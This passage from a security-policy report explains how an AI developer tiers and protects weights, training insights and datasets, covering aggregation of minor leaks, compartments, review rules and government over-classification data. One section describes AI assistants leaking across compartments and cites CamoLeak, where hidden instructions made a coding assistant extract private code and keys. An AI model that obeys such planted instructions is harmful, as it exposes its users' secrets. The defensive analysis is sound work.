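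The leaks can be worth much less in real research, where nobody tries every combination. If each choice helps or hurts regardless of the others, a rival can test one starting recipe and then change one choice at a time, which takes 13 trials in total. Eight leaks reduce that to five, saving 8 × 10^22 operations, about 500 times less than they would save in an exhaustive search.

But choices often interact. A faster training schedule might help only in combination with a particular way of keeping training stable, so a rival that tested each change separately would reject both. The rival would need more than 13 trials to find the pair, though published results and experience would keep the number far below 4,096. A leak that reveals which choices work together could be especially valuable to the rival.

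Rivals also begin with good guesses, so they learn little from confirming a choice found in every published recipe. Learning that the developer does the opposite could save them months. In practice, nobody gives them a list of the twelve questions, so a planning document that names the questions without answering them might be more useful to them than several of the answers.

The arithmetic shows how quickly small leaks add up, but it is a poor way to set a tier. The developer could instead give the set of items to researchers who don't know the recipe and ask which experiments they would still need to run. A second group would plan its experiments without the items. The difference in compute between the two plans is a rough estimate of the replacement compute the set saves, and the developer can score the set like any other asset.

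### Work backwards from the secret

An inventory of 1,000 items contains 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million sets of three, so nobody can check every combination. A more practical method is to start with the top-tier assets and ask which low-tier items would together let a competent rival infer each one. The combinations below are invented examples.

| Low-tier items | What a rival could infer from the set | Piece to protect first |
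|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements, a chip order and a conference talk | The type, size and timing of the next model | The training ratio mentioned in the talk |
| A log of scores without settings, and a list of settings that includes failed runs | Which settings work, and which to avoid | The run numbers that connect the two |
| Code built from public methods, and configuration files | A working recipe | The configuration files |

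Job advertisements might show that a developer is hiring engineers for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. An order for 100,000 chips suggests a training run of about 3 × 10^26 operations over 90 days. Neither gives the model's size. A researcher might then mention at a conference that the developer trains on about 100 tokens for each active parameter.

With N active parameters, the run uses 100N tokens. A rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the run takes 6 × N × 100N, or 600N², operations. Setting this equal to 3 × 10^26 gives about 700 billion active parameters and 70 trillion tokens. The developer has to advertise its jobs and probably can't hide a large chip order for long, but the researcher could have left out the ratio of tokens to parameters.

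The experiment records are easier to fix. If one table has scores and the other has settings, a thief needs the run numbers to match them. Replacing the run numbers in one table with random codes, and keeping the key in a higher tier, removes most of the value of stealing both. Dates can also link the tables, so the developer should remove or blur those too.

In the last set, the code might show only that the program reads a value called "threshold", while the configuration file contains the number 0.37 with no explanation. A rival with both can run the method immediately. It is usually better to protect the values than the code, because many engineers need to read the code.

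### Labels, access limits and review

The simplest remedy is to give a collection its own inventory entry and a higher tier than any of its parts. Quist's objection applies less strongly to a company than to a government, because a developer's low-tier files are usually behind a login. A thief might need one break-in to steal a finished collection but a dozen to gather its parts. The higher tier adds little protection, though, if the parts are all in one shared folder or already public.

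Limits on bulk access make it harder to assemble a collection from inside. At ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want alerts when someone repeatedly copies material from several compartments to one place. They also suggest that software assemble sensitive components only when a job runs, then remove or restrict the combined copy. That would leave fewer complete sets to steal.

An insider who copies 50 documents a day can stay under a daily limit and still take 10,000 in 200 days. The monitoring system should also count what each person has opened over several months. Several insiders could still divide the work, much as the district court imagined separate people requesting the Army's ratings.

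Even an honest employee may accumulate a sensitive set of items by doing their job. Quist considers a rule under which 100 different Confidential items would together count as Secret. Somebody cleared only for Confidential material could then pass that threshold by reading one report with 60 items and another with 50. Quist finds the rule sound in theory but probably unworkable. A developer that monitors totals should use them to start a review rather than to move an employee's files automatically into a higher tier.

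Computer hardware has a related weakness. Thiergart and colleagues warn that current AI chips cannot prevent "composition attacks", which get data out by combining operations that are each authorised and so pass individual checks.

The remaining remedy is review before publication, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add at ISL4 for papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive insights. A reviewer who reads only the new document will miss what it reveals in combination with earlier releases. Quist's standard is to assume that the reader is an expert who knows everything already public on the subject. To apply it, reviewers need a record of what the company has released, including job advertisements and purchasing notices that research staff never see. That record would be a useful guide for a rival, especially if it included the reviewers' comments, so it needs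 a high tier.

Reviewers should expect to miss some combinations, because they can't know what a rival has learned privately or what another company will publish next month. If reviews take too long, researchers might also explain their work in informal conversations instead, which are harder to check.

### Compartments from ISL2 to ISL5

Compartments divide information among groups of people, so that no single leak reveals the whole. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest several boundaries, such as between network designs and data-processing methods, or between current capabilities and future research plans. They leave the choice to each company.

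If the developer in the earlier example divided its twelve choices equally among three compartments, a thief who broke into one would still have 256 recipes to try. Breaking into two would leave 16. The protection depends on the thief having to break into each compartment separately, which the higher insight security levels try to ensure.

In Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' fictional company, the data researcher asks about another team's training recipe. This example also shows how much a thief could gain at each level.

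| Level | How the company separates the teams' information | What a thief gains by compromising the data team |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No compartments | The recipe itself, because any employee's login opens every team's repository |
| ISL2 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it | The data team's files and the summary it received |
| ISL3 | Codewords, lists of authorised people, automatic access control | The same files, but collecting more from other compartments risks setting off alerts |
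| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; restrictions follow copied and derived files | No way to decrypt the recipe, even with full control of the data team's servers |
| ISL5 | Separate buildings, networks, suppliers and staff for the most sensitive compartments | No digital route to the recipe; the thief needs a new operation against its owners |

Separation at ISL2 is informal and depends on managers' judgement. A summary table in the study also includes compartment authorisation lists at ISL2, but the study's detailed descriptions put them at ISL3, which fits better with informal separation at ISL2.

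At ISL3, the company writes down what each compartment contains and gives each one a codeword that doesn't describe its contents. The list matching codewords to contents is sensitive because a thief could use it to work out where to look. When someone leaves a compartment, their access ends automatically on all connected systems.

ISL4 makes the boundaries much harder to cross by accident or by abusing an administrator's account. If the researcher copies part of the summary into a new document, the operating system marks that document too and blocks unauthorised exports. The company removes databases shared between highly sensitive compartments where it can, and independent testers look for forgotten routes between the compartments.

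At ISL5, nobody works in two of the most sensitive compartments at once, and a transfer between them may involve a cooling-off period. An attacker therefore has to recruit a separate insider or carry out a separate physical break-in for each compartment.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that at ISL4 an attacker with full control of the data team's servers learns nothing about the recipe's compartment. This is slightly overstated, because those servers hold the summary that the recipe's owners sent. One summary may be harmless, but a team that asks a new question every month could receive enough answers to reconstruct much of the recipe. The recipe's owners should keep a list of everything they sent to each team and check each new answer against it.

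Compartments also leave some people who see the whole, because somebody has to combine the parts for the final training run and senior managers need to compare projects. The aim is to keep that group small and apply the strictest controls to its members.

### AI assistants as a route between compartments

An AI assistant with wider access than its users can carry information between compartments, as it can between code repositories. If the data researcher asks the assistant why a training run became more efficient, it may find the recipe and explain it to her, even though she has never opened a restricted file. The access log may show only that the assistant opened one.

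The assistant can leak the information by accident, an attacker with an ordinary employee's login can ask for it, or hidden instructions in a document can cause the assistant to disclose it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite CamoLeak, a 2025 demonstration in which security researchers used hidden instructions to extract code and keys from private repositories through GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant. The demonstration involved a commercial product, so it shows that such an attack is possible but not how often it happens inside AI companies.

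An AI assistant can aggregate low-tier information even if it is limited to files that its user may read. An employee might be allowed to read 5,000 low-tier documents but never have time to. The assistant can read them all in one session and write a page on what they imply about the next model. It is therefore much less safe than it used to be to assume that nobody will bother to combine them.

The developer could count every document the assistant reads towards the user's access total, and treat a summary of many teams' documents as a new item that may need a higher tier. It could also give each sensitive compartment its own assistant, with no shared memory or search index. Separate assistants would be less useful, since finding connections between teams' work is one of the main reasons to have an assistant.

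Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also advise against indiscriminately using highly sensitive insights to train models whose answers people outside the company can see. The same caution makes sense between compartments within the company. Even an AI system that searches company-wide logs for spies should report its findings only to a small security team, because otherwise it could become a convenient way to search every compartment.

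### Limit what the mosaic argument can justify

The aggregation effect can seem to justify hiding everything, because almost any fact could reveal something when combined with others. Pozen objects that agencies have applied this reasoning, known as the mosaic theory, in unfalsifiable ways. If an official won't say what the other facts are, nobody can show that the claim is wrong. *The Mosaic Theory* (Jaffer, 2010) distinguishes the uncontroversial fact that information can become more significant in combination from the use of that fact to argue for secrecy. According to Just Security, the US government has used this argument increasingly often to resist information requests since the 11 September 2001 attacks.

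The same thing could happen inside a company. A manager who doesn't want an evaluator to see a poor safety result could say that it might help an attacker who already had other information, which would be true of nearly every result.

A developer can limit the argument by raising an item's tier for aggregation only if the person proposing it can write down four things:

1. The other items in the set, and how a plausible thief could get them.
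2. The conclusion that the whole set would reveal, which neither the individual items nor public sources already do.
3. The harm or lasting uplift that would put this conclusion in the higher tier if it were a single document.
4. Why protecting this item would prevent the conclusion or delay it substantially.

The second and third conditions follow the two in the executive order. The fourth comes from the keystone principle and prevents a developer from restricting a file that a thief could easily do without. If protecting any one of several items would work equally well, the developer should choose the one whose restriction would disrupt the least work. If protecting one would not be enough, the developer should protect them all.

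The conference talk passes this test. The training ratio would let a rival complete an estimate of the model's size using the chip order and job advertisements that are already public, and the audience would lose little if the talk left it out. The job advertisements fail because a rival could do the calculation without them. The poor safety result also fails unless the manager can name the other information it would be combined with and the attack that the combination would make possible.

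The explanation describes how to assemble the secret, so it may be too sensitive to circulate. A cleared person from outside the team can read it and test it by having two groups of researchers try to work out the secret, one with the item and one without. If both groups succeed, the item adds little and can stay in its original tier. If both fail, the set of items may be less revealing than its owner thinks, though a state with more time might do better.

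The executive order told officials not to classify information when there was significant doubt about the need. That is a sensible default for commercial secrets, because too much restriction slows ordinary work. But if an item might, in combination with others, reveal something that could help someone kill large numbers of people, the developer should restrict it while a specialist checks, and set a fixed date for the decision.

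The order also encouraged people with authorised access to challenge classifications they believed were wrong, and required agencies to offer an impartial review and protect challengers from retribution. A developer should let its staff challenge an aggregation claim in the same way, because they are often the first to notice that a supposedly secret combination is already in a published paper.

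## Assign the tiers and keep them current: a worked example

Suppose a fictional developer, Merrow, assigns its tiers on 4 January 2027. It has just finished training a frontier model that it plans to release in April. Two people score each asset on the four scales, one of which is harm. The lowest of the other three scores is the asset's lasting uplift, and its overall score is the higher of harm and lasting uplift.

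Merrow has four tiers. An overall score of 5 puts an asset in Tier 4, a 4 in Tier 3, a 2 or 3 in Tier 2, and a 1 in Tier 1. Each tier should stop attackers whose operational capacity (OC) level matches the tier's number, so Tier 4 should stop standard state operations (OC4) and Tier 3 should stop crime syndicates and insiders (OC3). Scores of 2 and 3 share a tier because defences against OC2 attackers take little staff time, so Merrow would save almost nothing by giving assets that score 2 weaker protection.

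Merrow would like Tier 4 to stop OC5 operations as well, but it can't yet get SL5 protection. It records this shortfall in each Tier 4 entry.

| Asset | Harm | Uplift, replacement, shelf life | Tier | Deciding criterion | Attacker to stop | Review by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier model | 5 (range 4–5) | 5, 4, 3 | 4 | Harm | OC4 | 31 March 2027 |
| Its variant without safety training | 5 (range 4–5) | 5, 4, 3 | 4 | Harm | OC4 | 31 March 2027 |
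| Small distilled model | 5 (range 2–5) | 3, 2, 2 | 4, provisional | Harm, not fully tested | OC4 | 15 February 2027 |
| Narrow biology model | 5 (range 3–5) | 2, 4, 4 | 4, provisional | Harm, not fully tested | OC4 | 28 February 2027 |
| Last year's model | 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | Harm | OC3 | 30 April 2027 |
| Large unpublished insight | 2 | 5, 4, 4 | 3 | Lasting uplift | OC3 | 31 March 2027 |
| Training code | 2 | 5, 4, 4 | 3 | Lasting uplift of the insight it contains | OC3 | 30 June 2027 |
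| Held-out dangerous-capability test | 4 (range 3–4) | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | Harm | OC3 | 30 June 2027 |
| Expert dataset | 1 | 4, 3, 3 | 2 | Lasting uplift | OC2 | 30 April 2027 |
| Next year's roadmap | 1 | 4, 3, 2 | 2 | Lasting uplift | OC2 | 30 June 2027 |
| Headline scores | 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 1 | Short shelf life | OC1 | Release day |
| Product code | 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 1 | Rivals have equivalents | OC1 | 4 January 2028 |

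Four of these twelve assets are in the top tier, a share that would be far too high for a whole inventory. But Merrow's inventory has 300 entries, and nearly all of the other 288 are ordinary documents and software in Tiers 1 and 2.

The training code would be in Tier 2 without the insight. Merrow plans to move the insight's code to a small restricted repository by June and then rescore the rest. The product code's entry has a separate note about integrity, because tampering is the bigger danger there.

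### The three hardest placements

The distilled model was trained on the new frontier model's answers and is about a fiftieth of its size. The product team wants to put it on customers' phones in April and points out that it scored only 2 for harm in hacking tests. But its biology tests won't finish until mid-February, so its harm score could still be anything from 2 to 5, and Merrow uses the highest possible score, 5, to set the tier.

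Merrow keeps the model in Tier 4 and runs its biology tests first. Six weeks of inconvenience is worth accepting because anyone can copy weights from a phone. If the result is 2, the model can drop to Tier 2 once engineers have checked that its weights don't reveal the insight. If the result is 4, Merrow will have to run the model on its own servers and give up the phone version.

The insight is a training method with a compute multiplier of 3. One of the two scorers rated its harm 2, while the other rated it 5 because a state could use it to train a model as dangerous as Merrow's. They then agreed to assume that the thief was a state with 20,000 chips. The insight would cut that state's training time from 289 days to 96. But Merrow expects an equivalent open model in about four months, so the theft would bring the danger forward by less than four weeks. They agreed on 2 and noted in the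 entry that the score depends on the open model arriving.

The insight's uplift could be 4 or 5, because Merrow's main rival is eight months behind and estimates of the lead time from the insight run from 2.3 to 12 months. Lasting uplift is 4 either way, because difficulty of replacement and shelf life are both 4 and cap it there. The insight therefore goes in Tier 3. This is a concern, because a foreign state is one of the most likely thieves and Tier 3 isn't designed to stop one. Merrow's managers could reasonably make an exception, but they decide not to because the 60 researchers who use the method every week would all have to work under Tier 4 rules. They record that a state could probably steal the insight.

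The held-out test has 200 questions about dangerous biology, with model answers. A thief would learn little from most of the questions, but a specialist thinks a few of the answers might help someone cause deaths. Merrow could list the questions in Tier 2 and the answers in Tier 3, but it keeps them as one entry for now because graders use them together.

The scores also don't measure the most likely damage from a leak, which is that a later model memorises the answers and looks more dangerous than it is. This is a loss of integrity, so Merrow records it separately and keeps a second, unused set of questions.

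### What copies and new models inherit

Within months these twelve assets will have hundreds of descendants, and nobody will have time to score each one from scratch. Merrow uses three rules for models:

- A copy keeps the tier of the original wherever it is stored. Backups count as copies, and so do compressed versions that store the weights as less precise numbers.
- A fine-tuned version starts in the tier of its base model or of its new training data, whichever is higher. It can't go below the base model's tier, because most of the base model's abilities survive fine-tuning and a thief may be able to restore the rest cheaply.
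- A distilled model starts in its teacher's tier, but its own tests can lower it. It may never have learned the teacher's most dangerous skills.

Fine-tuning can also make a harmless model dangerous. If a team trains a Tier 1 model on virus sequences, the new version needs its own tests, whatever tier the data were in.

Each entry names the asset's parent so Merrow can find all of a model's descendants at once. When a parent moves up a tier, its descendants move up the same day, but when it moves down, someone has to check each fine-tuned version first, since one may contain a customer's private records. This is easier with fewer copies. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want working copies of sensitive data to expire automatically after a set time or at the end of a project. Merrow could do the same for its Tier 3 documents without adopting the rest of ISL4.

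New models need a tier before anyone has tested them. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues covers models that pass a capability threshold, which an untested model hasn't yet done. A developer that read this literally could leave its newest weights without the strictest protection for weeks.

Merrow therefore assigns a provisional tier before training starts. Any model that exceeds the compute threshold, or meets one of the exceptions for hazardous data, top-tier teacher models and harmful skills, goes in Tier 4. All other new models start in Tier 2. The biology model took about 6 × 10^21 operations, far below the threshold, but it started in Tier 4 because its training data included virus sequences.

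If the tests are late, the provisional tier stays in force. After 30 days, a senior manager has to find the testers or cancel the project. Without this deadline, the provisional tier could easily become permanent.

### Who may lower a tier

Any employee can raise an asset's tier for ten working days by writing down a reason. The asset's owner may propose a lower tier and supply the evidence, but two other people have to approve it because a mistaken downgrade can be impossible to undo.

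The head of security and a specialist in the relevant danger must approve lowering a tier based on harm. They need new tests of the model with its refusals removed, or a comparison with a specific open model under the same conditions. For a tier based on lasting uplift, the head of security and a senior researcher from another team must approve the change, and the evidence could be a published paper or a rival's product. Storage costs, a release deadline, the asset's age and the fact that nobody seems to have stolen it so far are never enough to justify lowering a tier.

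Suppose the storage team asks to move last year's model to Tier 1 because customers stopped using it in November. The specialists find that an open model matches it in hacking but not in biology, so last year's model keeps its harm score of 4 and stays in Tier 3. The storage team could still get what it wants by deleting the copies that nobody needs.

### Events that force a review

Review dates catch slow changes, but some events can't wait for the next date.

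| Event | What to score again | First step |
|---|---|---|
| A new test result, or a better method for drawing out dangerous abilities | The tested model, its descendants, and older models the method might work on | Raise the tier the same day if harm goes up |
| Publication of a secret method or a close equivalent | The insight, the code that contains it, and weights restricted because they reveal it | Ask a researcher from another team to compare the two |
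| Release of an open model that may be equivalent | Every model whose tier depends on the same danger | Test both models under the same conditions |
| Suspected theft | The asset, everything stored with it, and anything that would make it more useful | Keep the tier and restrict related assets |
| A release or a new use, such as running on customers' devices | The model, its test results and its release plan | Check what outsiders will be able to extract |
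| A large change in a rival's chips or progress | Insights and datasets | Estimate lead time again |
| A supplier or partner needs a copy | The shared asset | Check that the partner can meet the tier's requirements |

A better testing method can raise the tier of a model that hasn't changed. If Merrow's testers find a way to get twice as many correct answers out of the new model, they should try it on last year's model too.

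After a suspected theft, an asset's tier should fall only if the thief posts the asset publicly or an equivalent appears, even if staff argue that the secret is already out. If one state has Merrow's training code, that doesn't give it to terrorists or to other rivals. The theft also makes some related assets more valuable. A thief who already has the code may lack only the configuration files, so Merrow would move those to a higher tier until it knew what the thief had taken.

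Merrow also needs a way to notice a theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include the "canary trap" among their ISL4 measures. A company gives each group a slightly different version of a sensitive document, so if one version turns up outside the company, the differences show which group it came from. The altered details have to be harmless, or a researcher might waste weeks on a wrong setting.

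### What government figures show about over-classification

The US government has sorted secrets into levels for decades, and its figures suggest that labels spread quickly and are removed slowly. An official makes an original classification decision when they judge that information needs protection. A derivative decision applies that label to a new document that uses the same information. In the 2016 fiscal year there were 39,240 original decisions and 55.2 million derivative ones, according to infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017). That is about 1,400 derivative decisions for each original one, so a single mistaken label can end up on many documents.

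Many derivative classification decisions are trivial. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes an agency that said it had created hundreds of classified documents. Inspectors found that most of these were email replies or forwarded copies.

The same inspectors examined 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34%. The most common fault was a missing list of sources, and a document can lack one and still be at the right level, so the 34% isn't a rate of over-classification. The inspectors also read nine classification guides, which tell staff how to label each type of information, and found eight deficient in some way. Three of them failed to give specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the reader. Another agency had an acceptable guide, but none of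 the employees the inspectors interviewed there knew it existed.

Appeals come closer to testing whether the labels were right. In fiscal 2024 an interagency panel reviewed 33 documents that agencies had refused to declassify. It released 20 in full and six in part, and upheld seven refusals. So, at least by the time of the review, agencies were withholding too much in 79% of these documents. But people presumably appeal when they expect to win. Some of the documents were also very old, including a set about American involvement in Laos in 1961, so much of the secrecy may have been justified at first.

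The appeals panel is also slow. It decided 14 appeals that year and closed 44 others for administrative reasons, while 34 new ones arrived. About 1,200 were waiting, and at that pace the panel would need 50 years to clear the queue.

Expiry dates help only if someone acts on them. In fiscal 2011, agencies set 70% of their original classification decisions to last ten years or less, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012). Yet the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) complains that important records of the 9/11 Commission are still classified more than two decades after the attacks, against the commission's wishes. They include a 7,000-word summary of intelligence briefings and 17 interview transcripts.

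Allowing fewer people to classify information hasn't solved over-classification either. The number of people with authority to make original classification decisions fell from 2,362 in fiscal 2011 to 1,661 in fiscal 2024. The Information Security Oversight Office thinks many of those who remain don't need that authority, and it still calls over-classification a longstanding, systemic issue.

Labels probably spread in a company in almost the same way as in government, since Merrow's staff also forward emails and copy old slides. But many government secrets stay sensitive for well over ten years, and almost no training method would, so a company has to review its labels every few months.

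Company managers also have an incentive to lower labels, because over-classification slows their company's research. Government officials may not have that incentive. In a company racing to release a product, labels that are too low could be the bigger danger. But outsiders can appeal against a government label and usually can't challenge a company's, so an embarrassing safety result could stay restricted for longer at a company.

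Companies that hold classified government information are a closer comparison. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, studied the inspections of these contractors. ExecutiveGov reports that inspectors recorded 815 violations in more than 4,600 security reviews in fiscal 2025. Nearly 60% were "data spills", in which classified information turned up on an unclassified system. The true number of violations could be much higher, because the responsible agency carried out less than 40% of its required inspections, according to HSToday's *GAO*. These companies were applying the government's labels rather than their own, and the figures don't show whether the labels were too high, but they suggest that a correct label often fails to keep information where it belongs.

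### Signs that a scheme is failing

A crowded top tier is the easiest failure to spot. Merrow could track the share of new entries that go straight into Tier 4 and investigate if it passes 10%. It could also pick ten Tier 4 entries and ask their owners what harm a theft would do. If several owners can say only that the asset is "sensitive", the scorers have stopped using the scales.

Labelling can also fail when labels start to depend on where a file is stored. Everything on one server has the same tier, and a file's tier changes when someone moves it. To check for this, the security team can choose 20 assets, search for every copy of each and compare the labels. A Tier 3 recipe with an unlabelled copy in a shared slide folder is Merrow's equivalent of a data spill.

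Overdue reviews, or reviews that always confirm the existing tier, are signs that nobody is lowering old labels. So is a person who has authority to change labels but never does. Inspectors from the Information Security Oversight Office found four people at one agency who had authority to classify but had made no classification or declassification decision in nearly 15 years. If Merrow raises 40 labels in a year and lowers two, it should check a random sample of the rest.

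AI could reduce the work these checks take. The State Department has too many old diplomatic cables for people to review, so it began testing AI-assisted review in 2022 and had processed 450,000 cables by June 2024. Merrow could use an internal model to flag labels that seem out of date, with people approving every move to a lower tier. The model would need access to nearly everything, so its transcripts would belong in Tier 4.

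Dangerous small models are easy to miss because training them hardly shows in the records of chip use. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, the biology model would have taken 64 chips less than three days. One warning sign is a research team that works with hazardous data but has no models in the inventory. Merrow should search its storage for weights files of every size and ask the owners of hazardous datasets who has trained models on the data.

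The last failure is the hardest to detect from the inventory, because the labels can all be correct while staff ignore them. Access requests may drop suddenly while the work continues. Staff may share logins, photograph their screens, give restricted files harmless names or discuss results on personal messaging apps. At ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend randomly checking how people handle sensitive material and tracking the results to find recurring problems. At ISL4, they add compulsory holidays and job rotation for people with the most access, so that someone else takes over the work and may notice a shortcut.

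Merrow should also measure how long staff wait for permission. If a researcher has to wait nine days for approval to spend an hour with a Tier 3 file, some people will find another way to get the file. Punishing them may only teach others to hide their workarounds better. Merrow could instead name a deputy who can approve routine requests the same day, and see whether the workarounds stop.
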